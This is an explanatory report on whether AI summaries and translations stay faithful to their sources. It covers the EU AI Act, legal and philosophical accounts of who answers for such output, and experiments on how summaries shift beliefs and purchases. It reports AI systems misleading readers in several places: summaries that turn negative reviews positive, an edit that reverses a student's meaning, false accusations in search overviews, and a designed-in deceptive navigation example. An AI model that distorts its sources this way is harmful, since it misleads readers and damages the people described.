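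### What the EU's AI Act exempts from marking

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect its artificial origin. The duty does not apply to the extent that a system assists with "standard editing" or does not substantially alter the input data supplied by the deployer (the person or organisation using the system) or the meaning of that data.

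A spelling correction fits the exemption easily. Translation is less clear, because it replaces every word while trying to preserve the meaning. A faithful translation is exempt if only the meaning must stay the same, but not if the wording must also stay substantially the same. A summary that drops most of a document has a weaker case, and "Drug X helps patients improve" changes the meaning of the clinic's note under any reading. An AI Overview is even further from the exemption, because the user supplies only a question and the system builds an answer from pages the user never provided.

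The exemption is easier to apply to a type of function than to a particular output. In the grammar correction example, Claude Haiku was asked for standard editing but reversed the student's reason, which substantially altered the text's meaning. A provider can't know whether the exemption covers such an edit without comparing the original and edited texts.

Article 50 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. Grünecker describes the code of practice on marking AI-generated content as non-binding. The firm argues that the code supports the Berlin court's view, because it does not treat providers as having authored everything their systems produce. But a marking rule is weak evidence of who is responsible for a false statement, because a provider may have to mark accurate text too, and marking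 a false statement does not correct it. The Munich court also held that the Act does not displace claims under national law, since the complaints procedure it creates adds to existing remedies.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The same sentence may therefore need a disclosure when a system publishes it automatically, but not when an editor has checked it and a newspaper has accepted responsibility for it.

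## When should a system answer for the faithfulness of its output?

When a system "answers for" a text, a person or company has to do the answering, because software can't explain itself or make amends. This is usually the provider, the company that offers the system to readers. Answering for a text is different from being at fault. A careful translator answers for every sentence she writes, including the correct ones, because she has to explain any mistake that someone finds. Legal liability is also different from blame, since a court can make a company liable for an AI summary without settling whether the company deserves the blame.

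### Four tests and the cases that defeat them

A provider might be answerable for an output because its system chose the wording, its system added a claim, the provider controlled the process, or readers can't check the result. The table shows whether each of these tests would make the provider answerable for four kinds of output, assuming the summary and the translation are faithful.

| Output | New wording | New claims | Control | Reader can't check |
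|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied snippet | No | No | Yes | No, if the page is open to all |
| Abstractive summary | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the source is long or hard to get |
| Translation | Yes | Only what the grammar forces | Yes | Yes, for most readers |
| Answer joining several sources | Usually | Often | Yes | Partly, because comparing pages takes time |

The wording test fails on "30 of 100 patients on drug X were hospitalised", which is false even though every word comes from the clinic's note. The test also doesn't settle what the provider is responsible for. A translator, for example, is responsible for matching the original but not for whether the original is true.

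The claims test is good at finding faults, but it can't explain why the provider had a duty. Finding a new claim in a summary requires comparing it with the source, and the provider needs a reason to make that comparison beforehand. Drivers likewise have a duty to take care before they hit anyone. The test also misses harmful omissions, such as the medical conditions that Gemma left out of women's care records.

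Control is too broad a test for whether a system should answer for the faithfulness of its output. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) contrast a carrier, such as a phone company, with a publisher, such as a newspaper. A phone company controls its network but doesn't answer for what callers say. Schneier and Sanders class AI Overviews as a publisher because the AI rewrites other people's words, so their argument depends on wording as well as control. Several parties can also share control. If someone downloads a model and runs it on a laptop, the developer controlled the training, but the user controls the source and the instructions.

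The checking test gives odd results when readers differ in what they can check. Meta's translation wrongly declared Siddaramaiah dead. Under this test, Meta would answer for the error to people who could read only the English, but not to people who could also read the Kannada, and Siddaramaiah himself would have no grounds for complaint.

It is better to start with what the provider offers readers. When it presents a text as an account of someone else's text, it invites readers to rely on that account being faithful, so it should answer for whether it is. This explains why a misleading extract is a fault even though the system wrote none of it. The four tests still help with other questions. New claims are evidence that the provider has failed, control affects which precautions we can fairly demand, and the difficulty of checking affects how strict we should be.

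A general warning that AI makes mistakes should not release a provider from responsibility for a summary's faithfulness, because the page still invites people to read the summary as an account of its sources. A statement such as "We have not compared this text with the pages below" would come closer to withdrawing that invitation, though few companies would want to print it.

### Selecting, reporting and vouching

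Answering for a text can involve duties to select fairly, to report the source correctly, and to vouch that the content is true. In *"Analytic Social Epistemology" and the Epistemic Significance of Other Minds*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2013) considers someone who tells you the temperature after looking at a thermometer. You depend on her to choose a good source, read it competently and report what she read. Goldberg adds that we expect people to be knowledgeable or reliable in what they assert, and hold them responsible when they aren't. Someone who says "it's 12 degrees" vouches for the temperature, while someone who says "the thermometer on the porch reads 12 degrees" vouches only for the reading.

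| Operation | Select fairly | Report correctly | Vouch for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked links | Which pages to show | Titles and addresses | No |
| Copied snippet | Which passage to show | Its meaning in context | No |
| Summary | What to keep | Everything it restates | No, if it presents the claims as the source's |
| Translation | Almost nothing to select | The whole text | No |
| Answer joining several sources | Which pages and passages to use | Each page it cites | Any connection it makes between them |
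| Open answer | Which evidence to use | Anything it cites | Yes |

In the Elmford example, that connection is the suggestion that drug X put people in hospital, and only the assistant's provider can answer for it.

A system can also break the duty to select fairly while reporting every page correctly. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass the retailer's shops. He calls this a kind of insincerity. The machine has no intentions, but its designers deliberately made it break the norm that drivers rely on. An assistant designed to favour advertisers' pages would wrong its readers in a similar way, even if every sentence matched its source.

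### What a faithful summary of a false source owes its reader

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, give an example of people reporting a claim without vouching for it. A policeman, Constable Azoulay, wonders how his wife Betty is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out laundry, who shouts to Betty's neighbour, who shouts to Betty. Her reply, "I'm fine", comes back along the same chain. Only Betty answers for whether she is fine, while the others answer for passing on her message accurately. If the constable objects that she was ill that morning, the paperboy can fairly reply that he is only repeating what he heard.

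If the clinic miscounted its patients, a summary that repeats the figure is still faithful, and its provider shouldn't be blamed for the clinic's mistake. But the summary should make clear whose claim it is. "The clinic reports that 30 of 100 patients improved" does this, while "30 of 100 patients improved" presents the clinic's claim as fact. The summary should also keep signs that help readers judge the source, such as a hedge or an angry tone.

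The paperboy's excuse has limits. If he had just seen an ambulance leave Betty's building, repeating only "she's fine" would relay the message accurately but treat the constable badly. Similarly, a system should mention any later correction in its input, preferably in a separate note.

The constable also chose to ask about Betty, and there was only one Betty to ask. A search assistant picks its own sources, so its provider has to answer for that choice too, such as the choice of Kremlin pages for the answer about Putin's presidency.

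An accurate report of a harmful accusation can still spread a lie. Under the repetition rule in English libel law, someone who writes that a neighbour calls Smith a thief is treated as having called Smith a thief. Proving that the neighbour said it is no defence. The writer is therefore responsible for the truth of the accusation as well as the accuracy of the report. The reasoning is that naming the accuser does little to reduce the damage to Smith.

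The defence of neutral reporting removes the duty to vouch for a reported claim in some cases. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), an American appeals court protected the New York Times after it reported a conservation group's charge that certain scientists were paid to lie about pesticides. The court limited this protection to accurate and disinterested reports of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation had made against public figures. Many American courts have not adopted the defence. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 has a related provision for accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute involving the person who sues. For these accounts, judges must ignore the publisher's failure to verify the accusation when they decide whether it reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest.

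As moral principles, the two rules differ on whether the public benefits from knowing that someone made an accusation, even a false one. People following a dispute between a conservation group and its critics need to know what each side alleges. But someone who reads a summary of anonymous reviews mostly wants to know whether the shop is honest, and who wrote the reviews hardly matters. So the repetition rule is the better default when an AI answer gives a stranger's accusation a large new audience. Neutral reporting fits better when a user asks for a summary of a letter she has received, since she already has the accusation.

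An overview that begins with "Yes", as the two in the Munich case did, would fail the neutral reporting test anyway because it endorses the accusation.

### Who answers when no person chose the words?

Goldberg's account of instruments places most of the responsibility on the reader. He argues that your reliance on a thermometer is "only as epistemically good as your own grounds for so relying", such as its past performance or your reasons for trusting the manufacturer. If an AI summary is like a thermometer reading, a reader who believes it without such grounds is mainly to blame if it misleads her.

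Freiman and Miller object that people who make and maintain instruments also have norms to follow. Goldberg later moved some way towards this view. In *Epistemically engineered environments* (2017), he still distinguishes instruments from speakers, but argues that users can have legitimate expectations of an instrument's designers and manufacturers. The comparison with a thermometer is also weak because a thermometer that was right yesterday will probably be right today, whereas a summariser's error rate can change greatly from one kind of document to another.

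Freiman and Miller also discuss a reply they credit to Goldberg, that a manufacturer vouches for a thermometer's general reliability but not for any single reading. A provider could similarly publish an error rate for its summaries and decline to answer for any particular one. The published rate would help a hospital choose software but do little for a patient whose record contained one of the errors.

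Nickel assigns responsibility to whoever puts the system to use. He calls this proxy speech and compares it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She chooses the bag and does the talking, but he has to answer if someone asks why he bought it. The responsible person or company need not have built the system. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and, according to Schneier and Sanders, lost. Nickel had described a very similar case in 2013, in which an airline disowns agreements made by its ticket-selling system on the grounds that they didn't reflect the company's intentions.

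Nickel's account did not apply to summarisers and translators, which he classified in 2013 as media, like telephones, because they drew no conclusions beyond their source texts. Current systems often draw such conclusions. By Nickel's reasoning, a system that turns the clinic's note into "Drug X helps patients improve" has started to act as an author, while a translator that keeps to its source is still a medium. But if the provider answers for faithfulness only once the system has become an author, Nickel's account has the same difficulty as the claims test.

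The main objection to making someone answer for a machine's output is that they may be unable to check it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that to assert something is to accept responsibility for defending it. They say a machine can't do that, so its output gives us no reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it. They compare AI output to the squawks of a parrot trained to say "That is red" when it sees something red. An observer who knows the parrot's record can learn from the squawk, but the parrot hasn't committed itself to anything. A person who vouches for the machine may have no idea how it reached a particular answer, and Sparrow and Flenady think it can be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they could not defend.

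This objection is much stronger for truth than for faithfulness. A provider may be unable to find out whether drug X works, but it can compare its text with the source, as the Munich court pointed out about search engines. Automatic checkers make mistakes, so we can't reasonably demand perfection, but we can demand that the provider make the comparison, measure how often it fails, and correct errors that people report. Sparrow and Flenady themselves accept that someone whose peers respect their judgement can be justified in vouching for a machine after observing its reliability for a long time.

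Freiman and Miller look for a position between instrument and speaker. They call a machine's words "quasi-testimony" when designers intended people to experience them much like human testimony, and when the words conform to a norm similar to those for human testimony. An automatic airport announcement qualifies, but a heart monitor's graph does not. They add "quasi" because the machines they had in mind differed from people in several ways, such as following scripts, working only in narrow settings and having no moral worth.

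Language models don't follow scripts in this sense, and Freiman and Miller wrote that machines capable of unscripted assertions would require a rethink. Freiman (2023) has since attempted one in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, which rejects both the instrument and the testimony accounts for such systems. Freiman (2024) proposed the term "AI-testimony" for output that states something, that a machine generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that seems to its audience like a human's. These conditions describe the reader's experience well, but they don't identify who should answer when the output is wrong. Nickel's proxy account does, which makes it more useful here despite its treatment of summarisers.

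### Could readers check the links?

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) shows that readers rarely follow links to check for themselves, which weakens the defense a provider might still offer that its links let them do so. Pew had the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025, covering 68,879 different Google searches. It reran the searches in April and found that 18% produced an AI summary.

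| What users did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries may not have caused the whole gap between 8% and 15%. They appeared more often for questions, and people with a quick question might have clicked less anyway. The 1% may also be slightly low, because Google may have changed some summaries before Pew repeated the searches, and Pew collected at most three links from each summary. But even if every click was an attempt to check the summary, about nine in ten visits did not lead directly to a page that could confirm it.

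Clicking a link is also only the start of checking. In Pew's data, 88% of summaries cited at least three sources, and a summary usually makes several claims. A reader cannot know in advance which claims lack support.

The figures on what readers do don't settle what they ought to do. A person about to take a new medicine should read more than a paragraph. But a summary is meant to save people from reading the source, so a provider who offers one can't fairly blame readers for not reading the source. Checking also takes less work overall when the provider does it, because one comparison before publication protects every later reader, while a reader who checks protects only herself.

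Readers' caution also cannot protect the people a summary describes. Schneier and Sanders mention the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom Google's AI summary falsely identified as a sex offender. He could not make strangers click the links to check the claim.

Schneier and Sanders also estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, by applying a 10% error rate to five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary. If only 18% do, as Pew found, the figure would be about 2,900 a second, and it would change again if ordinary searches had a different error rate. Even so, relying on readers to find the mistakes would leave most of them uncorrected.

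### When the question is leading

Users shape answers too. Someone who asks "Why is drug X so effective?" assumes that it is. If the sources don't support that claim and the assistant lists reasons anyway, the user shares responsibility for the mistake, but the provider is still responsible for presenting the claim as supported by its sources. A user who sincerely believes the claim has done nothing wrong by asking, and probably needs the correction more than a sceptic would.

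A one-sided request is different from a leading question. A user who asks only for the benefits that studies have reported knows that the list leaves out the harms. The provider has to report the benefits correctly but need not balance them, although a serious danger would still deserve a mention. If the user then sends the list to a friend as a summary of the evidence, she has misled the friend and, like Bart, is responsible for how she used the system's words.

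The user's share of the blame also depends on who introduced the leading wording. The word "scam" in the Munich searches practically invited an accusation, but Google's autocomplete had suggested it. Even a user who asks a loaded question can't give the provider permission to make false claims about somebody else. Most of the blame shifts to the user only when she deliberately coaxes a system into an accusation she knows is false and then publishes it.

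### What developers' own rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal, so OpenAI evidently expects people to hold it accountable for what its models write.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec treated text that a user supplies more leniently than text the model writes from nothing. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a model could transform restricted material, such as hazardous information or sensitive personal data, if the user had provided it. This exception did not cover sexual content involving minors. One argument for such leniency is that someone who already has a dangerous text gains little from a shorter version. The argument is weaker for translation, which can give a user access to a text she could not read before.

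In October 2026, OpenAI announced a version of its Model Spec organised around five values, including "faithfulness to human intent" (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the old version in philosophy and practice. Faithfulness to intent can conflict with faithfulness to a source. A manager who asks for an upbeat summary of a critical report may get what he wanted, while colleagues who read the summary learn little about the criticism.

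Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), hold actions that Claude takes on its own initiative to a higher standard than actions it takes on instruction. This standard concerns harm in general, but it suits summaries well. A user who asks for a summary of the clinic's note has requested a shorter version of it, not the added claim that drug X helps patients. By this standard, the claim is a worse fault in her summary than in an advertisement she had asked Claude to write.

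## Do AI summaries change what people believe and choose?

In experiments so far, AI summaries have usually changed what people believe and choose, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the summaries people saw. The largest effect was a rise of 31 percentage points in how often people would buy a product. The smallest statistically significant effect was a tenth of a point on a five-point scale of political opinion.

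### Bad reviews that became good ones

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) first measured how often a summary changes the tone of its source. Six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and several small open models, summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews. GPT-4o mini then labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and on average the summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42% of cases.

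The rates behind that average range from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B on reviews to 45.9% for Qwen3 4B on interviews. Some of the changes are probably labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues report in their replies to the paper's reviewers that GPT-4o mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of pairs would seem to change tone even if none did. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a review that is hard to label often has a summary that is also hard to label. Still, three of the models had rates between 14.5% and 16% on reviews, so their true rates could be much lower.

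The researchers then asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People said yes 52.3% of the time after reading the original reviews and 83.7% of the time after reading a model's summaries, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries.

The paper's abstract says people were "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the gap in percentage points between the rounded rates of 84% and 52%. In relative terms, they were 60% more likely.

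According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes of framing, in which a model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), each of the four models did this to only about 4% of the Amazon reviews. The models more often turned a positive review into a neutral summary, which happened to 6% to 7% of reviews with three of the models and 21% with the fourth.

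If 4% of summaries raised purchases by 31 points and the rest had no effect, the average rise across all summaries would be about 1.2 points. Summaries that make a good review sound duller could cancel that rise.

Summaries on real websites may lean more consistently in one direction. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan found that AI summaries of hotel reviews inflated sentiment by 0.23 on average, and by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels. The inflation was also larger for hotels with few reviews. These figures describe the summaries, so they don't show whether anyone booked a worse hotel as a result.

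The purchase experiment has other limits. It had no group that read a faithful AI summary, so some of the effect could come from reading a short, tidy paragraph instead of a rambling review. The statistical result implies roughly 700 choices, or about ten per person, but the researchers' test treats every choice as independent. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers' versions of a product, such as an electric kettle. If so, the rates measure which of two products people preferred, and many might have bought neither.

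One reviewer also objected that the paper never compared the models with human summarisers. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not say whether models or humans were worse, but replied that companies use models at a scale no human summarisers could match, so the question is whether the models' changes are acceptable. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to publish summaries at all, but a company that could pay an editor for its most-read pages would still want the comparison.

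### Where the 60% hallucination figure comes from

The 60% hallucination rate that news coverage often paired with the purchase result comes from a separate test about news, in which the models had no text to summarise. Live Science mistakenly wrote that AI hallucinated this often "when queried about the products".

Alessa and colleagues collected 2,801 political news items published after the models' training data ended, and made a false version of each by negating it. They asked the models whether each item was true. The published figure of 60.33% matches the average error rate of three small models on the real items. Llama 3 8B labelled 75% of the real items true, Llama 3.2 3B 35%, and Phi-3 mini only 9%. Phi-3 mini also rejected 98% of the false items, so it was labelling almost everything false.

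The training cutoff explains little of this. The same three models were wrong about 55% of the time on real news from 2016 to 2020, which they could have seen in training. The result is a good reason not to ask a small model without a search tool whether something happened last week, but it doesn't measure how often a model invents things when it is given the source.

### What the attempted fixes did

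Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to reduce these problems. The table shows five of them, used with Llama 3 8B on Amazon reviews. The last column shows the share of summaries that resembled the first third of the review noticeably more than the middle third.

| Method | Tone changed | Favoured the opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Making negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
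| Adjusting randomness while writing | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Summarising each third separately | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Telling the model not to alter the sentiment | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Shuffling the review's sentences | 21.2% | 11.5% |

The best result for tone was a fall from 14.5% to 13.6%, which is nine reviews in 1,000 and could easily be chance. All five methods also made the summaries favour the opening of the review more often, even summarising each third separately, which the researchers designed to give every part equal space.

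Some methods worked better on the news questions. When Phi-3 mini had to state its confidence in each answer, it correctly judged both the real and the false version of 29% of recent items, up from 8%. With the same method, Llama 3 8B's share fell from 21% to 19%. A company would therefore have to test a fix on its own model and kind of text.

### One-sided summaries on a search page

The purchase experiment used summaries that misrepresented their sources. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested summaries that added nothing to the page but reported only one side of it. (They are a different team from the one that audited Google's AI Overviews.)

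In April 2025, researchers showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of the results by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page. A control group of 396 people saw the same results without a summary.

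Participants then rated their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for a related policy, each on a six-point scale. The table shows the average difference from the control group, with a plus sign for a more favourable view.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
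| Policy support | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

The effects on attitudes are about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we randomly picked one person who had read a summary of benefits and one from the control group, the first would have the more favourable attitude about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

The paper reports that summaries changed all three outcomes, which is true when a single test covers both kinds of summary. On its own, a summary of benefits had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. The difference in strength between the two kinds was not significant for any outcome, so these results don't show that warnings persuade better than summaries of benefits.

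The summary's position mattered less than whether it appeared at all. Moving it from the middle to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. Neither position nor stance affected how much people trusted the summary or whether they would turn such summaries off, but people found summaries of harms more useful.

Summaries of benefits had a stronger effect on people who knew little about the topic and on those who trusted AI more. These results are less certain, partly because participants rated their familiarity only after seeing the page, which could have affected their ratings.

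Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in reading time between pages with and without a summary, so longer reading probably does not explain the summaries' effect. More likely, the summaries persuaded people by giving more weight to one side of the evidence. The study is strong evidence that selecting and rewording information can persuade people without adding anything new, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary AI Overviews, because the researchers had asked for one-sided summaries.

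### Accurate history with a slant nobody requested

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether AI summaries change readers' opinions even when nobody asks for a slant. They had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers either simply asked GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher or gave it instructions to adopt liberal or conservative opinions.

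Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Their answers were scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

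All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant. But the plain summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, yet a further analysis found moderate evidence against an effect in each group. An effect in the whole sample should exist in at least one part of it, so the overall result for plain summaries needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

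The evidence of an effect is firmer for the liberal summaries, since they moved all three groups by similar amounts. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives.

The experiment used Wikipedia as the baseline and had no group that took the survey without reading about the events. It therefore shows that the two texts had different effects, but not which one moved readers away from their existing views. The averages could look the same if Wikipedia's account leaned slightly conservative and GPT-4o's was neutral. In its favour, the paper found that GPT-4o also tended towards liberal framing for a wide range of similar events, even with a simpler request.

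Karell told PsyPost that he had half expected to find nothing (Dolan, 2026). The team had picked little-known events, and he thought famous ones, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have produced no effect because people already hold firm views about them.

### News articles rewritten by a model

Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) asked in *When AI Rewrites the News* how readers judge a rewritten article, not whether it changes their minds. Language models rewrote real political news in four versions, each combining neutral or extreme wording with balanced or one-sided framing. Forty-five Americans read each version, and another 45 read the original. Participants rated the bias and trustworthiness of what they read, how much they agreed with it and their emotional reaction.

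The paper is inconsistent about whether wording or framing mattered more. Its abstract says extreme wording increased negative emotions and lowered trust, while framing had subtler effects. Its introduction says wording changed little and framing had more influence on how biased the article seemed. These statements could both be true if they refer to different ratings, but the experiment was too small to settle much. With 45 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more between two versions, and that threshold is more than twice the attitude effect on the mock search pages.

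Readers saw balanced articles as especially biased when the wording was extreme, perhaps because strong language made the opposing side's arguments more irritating. A model that keeps both sides of a story but makes the language more vivid could therefore damage a publisher's reputation for fairness.

People trusted the article slightly more after being told that a model had modified it. However, they saw the original article at the same point in the survey, which may have reassured them more than the disclosure did. The models also left quotations out of some articles, which the researchers had not planned, so readers' responses to a "one-sided" version could partly reflect the missing quotations.

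### Do people remember that a claim came from AI?

Readers can discount a claim they doubt if they remember where it came from. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered studies on this, with 295 participants in the first and 242 in the second. Participants read standardised information about medication, then read an AI reply containing false claims of varying seriousness, and then chose a medication.

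In the first study, more serious hallucinations changed how people understood a risk and how they weighed a drug's onset against its duration. They also made people more likely to confuse the AI's claims with the original information. This confusion was greatest when the AI invented a causal mechanism, perhaps because an explanation connects the other facts and people can easily reuse it in their own reasoning.

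The second study recorded people explaining their choices aloud. When the AI's hallucinations were more serious, people used more of its material, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original evidence. They also reasoned less well about sources when they recalled the exchange. The effects were more limited when people later passed the information on or reflected on what had happened.

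Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested how well people remember sources, without using false claims designed to mislead them. They told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements on six websites. Three were AI sites such as ChatGPT, and three were human-written sites such as Wikipedia. In a surprise test, participants then saw these statements mixed with 42 new ones and had to say which site each had come from.

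People who remember nothing will still sometimes guess the right site, so the researchers used the pattern of wrong answers to estimate how often people truly remembered the site and how often they remembered whether it was an AI. Someone who has forgotten the site but remembers that it was an AI will guess among the three AI sites, so her wrong answers will mostly name another AI.

| What people remembered | Estimated probability |
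|---|---|
| Whether they had seen the statement | 0.79 |
| The exact website, if it was an AI site | 0.01 |
| The exact website, if it had human authors | 0.05 |
| That the author was an AI, having forgotten the site | 0.00 |
| That the author was human, having forgotten the site | 0.12 |

People remembered the statements well but almost nothing about their sources. Metzger and colleagues caution that participants may have ignored sources altogether, since they barely remembered human-written sites either. They were preparing for a quiz and had little reason to note the website. The result doesn't show that people remember AI sources less well than others, but it does suggest a limit to labels. The italics Apple gave its notification summaries may help a reader at first, but she may have forgotten them by the time she repeats the claim to someone else.

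### How far do these results apply to daily use?

The effects were larger when the researchers had done more to give the text a slant.

| Text people read | Study | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no slant asked for | Shu and colleagues | 0.14 |
| Model told to take a political view | Shu and colleagues | 0.13 to 0.28 |
| Model told to report one side | Xu and colleagues | 0.25 to 0.27 (attitudes) |
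| Summary chosen because it wrongly turned positive | Alessa and colleagues | About 0.7 |

The last figure is the two purchase rates converted to a roughly comparable scale. The comparison is loose because opinions about strikes are probably harder to change than a preference between headlamps. The first row is the most relevant to what an ordinary summary does, but it is also the least certain.

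All these experiments were short. Half of the participants in the search study finished it, including the questions, in under four minutes and 34 seconds. The search and history studies measured opinions straight after reading, so the effects could have faded by the next day. Daily users also see many summaries. If these all lean the same way, small effects might add up, as Karell, quoted by Dolan, suggests, but if they lean in different directions, the effects might cancel out. We can't tell which from a single exposure.

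The mock search page was artificial in several ways, which don't all bias the result in the same direction. Its links did not work, but Pew's browsing data show that people rarely click when a real page has an AI summary. The invented web addresses probably matter more, because participants could not choose to trust a health agency's result over the summary, as someone might on a real page. Participants were also paid to look at the page, whereas a person searching at home may scroll past the summary or care enough about the question to read everything.

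People at home also choose their own questions. Someone who already drinks raw milk is likely to search for its benefits, so a favourable summary may confirm a belief without changing it. Random assignment in these experiments removes the influence of people's existing beliefs on what they see, which makes the cause of the effect clear but leaves out much of how people search.

The stakes were also low for participants, who did not have to drink the milk or take the medication they chose. Alessa told UC San Diego that the impact could be "much more extreme" in a high-stakes setting. It could also be smaller, because people may check more carefully when a mistake matters more to them. These experiments did not vary the stakes, so they are not evidence for either prediction.

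## How much of a change in belief is due to the AI?

The answer depends on what we compare the AI's text with. If an AI changed people's minds, they believe something they would not have believed otherwise. "Otherwise" could mean if they had read nothing, the source, a faithful summary, or whatever they would have found without the AI.

An experiment on propaganda shows how much this baseline matters. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) used six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing, including one claiming that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote new articles on the same topics from a sentence or two of each original. Among the 8,221 Americans surveyed in December 2021, 24.4% agreed with an article's main claim without reading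 about the topic, 47.4% after reading the original, and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points compared with no article, but lowered it by 3.9 points compared with the originals.

### Splitting the change into steps

Let Y be average belief, measured here as the percentage of people who say that drug X works. Y₀ is the figure for people who read nothing, Y_S for those who read the source, Y_F for those who read a faithful summary, and Y_A for those who read the actual AI summary. Then

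Y_A − Y₀ = (Y_S − Y₀) + (Y_F − Y_S) + (Y_A − Y_F)

This is always true, because Y_S and Y_F cancel out. The table uses invented values.

| What people read | Say drug X works | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | – |
| The clinic's full note | 46% | +6 from the source |
| "30 of 100 patients improved on drug X and 20 of 100 on placebo, possibly by chance" | 47% | +1 from condensing |
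| "Drug X helps patients improve" | 52% | +5 from what the AI changed |

Of the 12-point change in belief, 6 points come from the clinic's note, 1 from shortening the note, and 5 from the AI's departure from what the note said. The 1 point is due to summarising rather than to using AI, because a careful human summariser would also have caused it.

The source's effect and the AI's effect are safer to report in percentage points than as shares of the total change. Suppose reading a discouraging source would lower belief from 40% to 34%, but reading the AI's summary of it leaves belief at 40%. The total change is zero, so the shares are undefined, even though the AI has cancelled the source's whole 6-point effect.

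### What would people have read otherwise?

Most people would never have read the clinic's note. If one in ten would have read it and the rest would have read nothing, average belief without the AI would be 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 46 = 40.6%. Offering everyone the AI summary raises it to 52%, so by this baseline the AI is responsible for 11.4 points. But a faithful summary would have produced 6.4 of those points, mostly by informing people who would otherwise have known nothing about the trial. The other 5 points are, as before, the difference between the AI's summary and a faithful one.

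The 11.4-point figure matters to someone deciding whether the feature should exist. The 5-point figure is a better measure of the harm from unfaithful wording, because it doesn't depend on how many people would have read the source.

On a real website, the alternative to an AI answer is a choice of several texts. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers of the Washington Post in October and November 2024. (They are a different team from the one that compared automatic checkers.) Some readers saw only ordinary search results from the newspaper's archive, while others also saw an AI answer, placed above the results, that linked to up to five articles.

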